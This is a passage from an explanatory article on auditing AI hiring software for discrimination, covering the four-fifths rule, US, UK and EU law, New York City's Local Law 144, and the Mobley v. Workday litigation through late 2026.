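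But the utility had a written policy that used sex, whereas managers who buy hiring software may not know that it responds to names. In the Workday case, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The plaintiff had argued that Workday knew about its tools' discriminatory effects, but under the appeals court's precedents, knowing about a policy's effects does not amount to intending them.

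That ruling concerned unequal results among applicants. An employer who reads an audit showing a name effect knows more specifically that the software scores the same application differently when the name suggests another race. If the employer keeps using the software unchanged, an applicant could argue that the employer has chosen to let race count. The argument is untested, but it means that the date an employer received an audit could become evidence.

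### The four-fifths rule

Suppose that 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software advances 60 men and 21 women. The selection rates are 30 percent and 21 percent, so the impact ratio for women is

0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70

Four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. Under these guidelines, if the ratio of a group's selection rate to the highest group's rate is below four-fifths (0.8), such as 0.70, it generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

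The rule is a rough screen. With so few applicants, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. If a large employer advances 50 percent of 20,000 men and 45 percent of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.90, but chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers.

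Auditors should be careful about applying the four-fifths rule to paired tests, because the rule is about an employer's own applicants, and in a paired test the auditor chooses the résumés. Claude 3 Haiku's ratio of 0.79 in the test by Gao and colleagues is just under the rule's threshold of 0.8, but adding strong candidates whom the model accepts under either name would push the ratio toward 1.

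### Federal policy since 2025

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability (Executive Order 14281). Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* describes a "fractured legal landscape" for the theory since then. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII against private employers, told its staff to close charges based only on disparate impact, according to a memo obtained by the Associated Press. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the EEOC has also deleted its guidance on assessing adverse impact from AI and other software.

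For AI, the practical loss may be smaller than it sounds. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that even before the order, the commission had never brought its own lawsuit over an employer's use of AI, though it filed a brief supporting the applicant in the Workday case.

Applicants can still bring their own disparate impact suits, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991 and an executive order can't repeal a statute. They now have to gather the evidence with less help from the government.

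### Direct and indirect discrimination in the EU and UK

The UK's Equality Act 2010 and the EU's equality directives distinguish direct from indirect discrimination, which correspond roughly to disparate treatment and disparate impact in US law. Employers can justify indirect discrimination if the rule that burdens one group is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, but they generally can't justify direct discrimination, except on grounds of age.

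Neither kind requires intent. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of pension age swim for free, and the pension age was then 60 for women and 65 for men. A 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not. The council only wanted to help pensioners, but the House of Lords held that it had directly discriminated against him, because he would have swum for free if he had been a woman. The court's comparison resembles a name swap. A claimant needs only facts from which a tribunal could infer discrimination, and the burden of proof then moves to the employer. A reliable name effect might well be enough to shift that burden.

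In the UK, a gap in selection rates can support a discrimination claim even when nobody can explain the gap. *Essop v Home Office* (2017) concerned a promotion test that older and ethnic minority candidates passed less often, for reasons nobody could identify. The Supreme Court held that the claimants didn't have to explain the difference in pass rates. That helps people rejected by opaque software, because selection rates seldom show why a gap exists.

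*Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), by Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth, argues that some algorithms discriminate directly, whereas most legal writing has treated biased algorithms as a problem of indirect discrimination. A system may use a criterion that is inseparable from a protected characteristic, as pension age was from sex. Amazon's penalty for graduates of two women's colleges comes close to this. Or the characteristic may influence the decision less openly, as it does when a biased interviewer marks a candidate down without realizing it. On this view, an employer who replaces the interviewer with software trained on that interviewer's decisions should not benefit from the more lenient rule on indirect discrimination.

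Philipp Hacker, in *Teaching Fairness to Artificial Intelligence* (2018), takes the more common view that algorithms will rarely discriminate directly. Software usually relies on features merely correlated with a group, and UK courts have wanted a near-exact match before treating a substitute as the characteristic itself. Many women have no career gap and some men do, so a penalty for gaps would be indirect discrimination, which the employer could try to justify by showing that gaps predict performance.

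Names fall somewhere between these cases. A few white women are called Lakisha, so the name doesn't correspond exactly to race. But a first name has no bearing on how well someone keeps accounts, so it's hard to see what legitimate use the software could make of it. An employer might reply that the software was reacting to social class, which UK law does not protect. An auditor who had matched the names on class could better answer this.

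### What New York City makes employers publish

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-known law to require bias audits of hiring software. Its main requirements are that employers must commission an independent audit every year, post the results and tell candidates that they use such a tool (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's rules (2023) require a selection rate and an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic category. They don't require a paired test, and they don't cover age or disability.

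Some software gives a score and does not select anyone. The rules, which American Legal Publishing hosts, then have the auditor calculate the median score of all applicants and a "scoring rate" for each group, meaning the share of its members who score above that median. This can make a gap look smaller than it is at the top of the list. Suppose that equal numbers of men and women apply, their scores follow bell curves of equal width, and women average a fifth of a standard deviation less:

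| Cut-off | Men above it | Women above it | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 54% | 46% | 0.85 |
| Top 5 percent | 6.0% | 4.0% | 0.66 |

The employer would publish 0.85 even if its recruiters only ever looked at the top 5 percent.

When a group is small, a single selection can also change its impact ratio substantially. In one of the city's own sample tables, the software selected 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native applicants, giving an impact ratio of 0.789. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been about 0.90. The same table excludes 250 people whose sex or race was unknown.

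An auditor without enough historical data may use test data, which ETO AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* defines as data that isn't historical. That definition doesn't exclude counterfactual pairs, but a ratio calculated from them would not be comparable with another company's ratio from real applicants.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, subject to the ordinary discrimination laws, but the employer must publish the result. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), civil penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

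In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The state's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city had found one (*NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The city had particular trouble enforcing the law when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to a summary from the comptroller's office reposted by 100percentbronx (2025). Applicants then often don't know that software screened them, so they have no reason to complain.

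The lack of an audit on a company's website could therefore mean that the company uses no such tool, thinks the law doesn't cover its tool, or is breaking the law.

### Testing under the EU AI Act and US state laws

The EU's AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Its provider must examine the training and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The provider must also manage risks throughout the system's life, keep technical documentation, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Employers must monitor the system in use and keep its logs. The Act prescribes neither impact ratios nor paired tests, so a provider could use either as part of its evidence. It also permits processing sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect bias, under strict conditions.

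These duties were set to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's member states and the European Parliament agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027. The equality directives still apply in the meantime.

Among U.S. state rules, California's bears most directly on audits. Since October 2025, its employment regulations have treated anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, as relevant to discrimination claims and defenses. A court can consider the testing's quality, recency and scope, what it found, and how the employer responded. Under those criteria, a single name-swap test run two software versions ago would carry little weight. Employers must also keep data from automated decisions for four years, which would allow an old application to be rerun during that time if the software is still available.

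Since January 2026, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI in hiring in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. Outcomes therefore matter whatever the employer intended, but the law does not require an audit. Mills reports that Connecticut's SB 5, in force since October 1, 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defense to discrimination claims, such as by saying that the software made the choice.

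Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that called for impact assessments and reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Legislators then postponed its start from February to June 2026 and worked on a narrower replacement. Employers there should check the current text before designing an audit around the 2024 version.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley sued Workday in February 2023, in what became the most closely watched American case. Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression and a degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's platform and been rejected every time. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job much like the one he was already doing at the same company as a contractor.

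Judge Lin's July 2024 order let the disparate-impact claims over race, age and disability proceed. At that stage, a judge assumes that the allegations are true and decides whether they make a plausible claim. The order therefore contains no finding that Workday's software discriminates.

Workday argued that, as a software vendor, it fell outside the discrimination laws. Lin held that a vendor can count as an employer's agent, and so be liable, if the employer has delegated to it a traditional hiring function such as rejecting candidates. By contrast, a spreadsheet company would not be liable if an employer used its program to filter out everyone over forty, because the program would play no part in the choice. Lin also asked Workday to imagine a vendor that secretly built its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that the employer could not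 be liable for intentional discrimination unless it knew what was happening. Lin reasoned that if the vendor couldn't be liable either, nobody would be.

Lin thought it plausible to infer a disparity from 100 rejections across so many employers, but the rejections would be much weaker as proof. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), drawing on Reuters for *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, gives the plaintiffs' figures of more than 356 million applications through Workday and more than 27 million job offers in 2024. That is roughly one offer for every thirteen applications, and the odds for sought-after office jobs are probably much worse. If each application had a 2 percent chance of success, independently of the others, about 13 percent of people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time.

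In May 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California preliminarily certified a nationwide collective for the age claim, which allowed other applicants aged forty and over to join. Preliminary certification also required only a modest showing that Workday's recommendation system amounted to a common policy.

### The 2026 rulings

Workday next argued that the federal age law lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have held the same, according to HR Dive, but the district court hearing Mobley's case decided the other way in 2017. Lin refused to dismiss the age claims in March 2026, according to MLex's *Workday partly loses bid to dismiss US discrimination claims* (2026), but dismissed claims under California's employment law and the federal disability law. The courts still disagree, so a higher court could still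 end the age claims without anyone examining the software.

The most important ruling for auditors came on May 29, when a magistrate judge denied the plaintiffs' request for the results of Workday's own bias tests. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) explains that attorney-client privilege applied because Workday had stated that its lawyers chose the data, that the purpose was legal advice and that it had not given the data to a regulator. The judge held that Workday did not waive the privilege by mentioning its bias testing in a public fact sheet. The plaintiffs also failed to get customers' applicant data from Workday, because they hadn't shown that Workday had a legal right to obtain it on demand. They did win access to reports on the makeup of Workday's own workforce, since Workday uses the same tools itself.

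The ruling gives companies a reason to run audits through their lawyers, who can then keep bad results private. But a company that wants a court to count careful testing in its favor, as California's regulations allow, will probably have to show the court the tests.

In June, Lin let revised California claims proceed because Workday allegedly builds and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Maatman and colleagues also describe a revived disability claim in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. One plaintiff, whose claim concerns asthma and surviving cancer according to HR Dive, alleges that hiring algorithms can pick up signs of illness such as medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery. Swapping names on résumés would not detect this, but an auditor could compare otherwise identical résumés with a gap for medical treatment, an equally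 long gap for another reason such as travel, and no gap.

### The fight over group claims

On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent nationwide classes of applicants. Workday replied on November 10 with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes. One opposes the classes, and the other asks the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. If the court agrees to break it up, they would have to pursue their claims individually. Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

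Workday mainly argues that these people do not share a common experience. The case concerns three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters. Two companies built them using different data, and each customer decides which to switch on and how to configure them. Workday says that for most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that any of the features scored or ranked them. It adds that the plaintiffs' declarations report the same rejections and lack of response from 112 employers that had enabled a feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

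That comparison would be a poor test of whether the software disadvantages older people, though it partly answers anyone who treats a rejection as evidence of biased software. Most job applications are rejected with or without software, so a feature could raise older applicants' rejection rate from 95 to 97 percent without any of them noticing. Detecting that increase would require rejection rates by age, and Workday says the data exchanged in the lawsuit contains no ages. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age and declined to give an opinion on causation.

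These are one side's arguments, and the court has not ruled on any of them. The table shows what would help each side on the questions a trial would have to settle.

| Question | Evidence that would help the applicants | Evidence that would help Workday |
|---|---|---|
| Did the software score them? | Logs with a score or rank for each application | Logs showing that the feature was off, or that recruiters never saw its output |
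| Did one group do worse? | Lower recommendation rates for that group within the same jobs | Similar rates within the same jobs |
| Did the software cause it? | A wider gap after an employer switched the feature on; paired tests of the version then in use | No change after the switch; recruiters who decided independently of the scores |
| Was there a good enough reason? | An alternative that works as well with a smaller gap | Proof that the scores predict performance in the job |

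If an applicant's age is missing, an auditor could estimate it from the graduation year, which Mobley's résumé gives as 1995. Some people graduate late, but the estimate may be good enough to compare rates for thousands of applicants. To test for race, an auditor with access to the software could replace Morehouse with a college of similar standing on Mobley's own résumé and score it again for the jobs he applied for. If the version with Morehouse consistently scored lower, that would be strong evidence that the software had lowered his scores. The logs matter because this test would not establish that an employer had acted on those scores.
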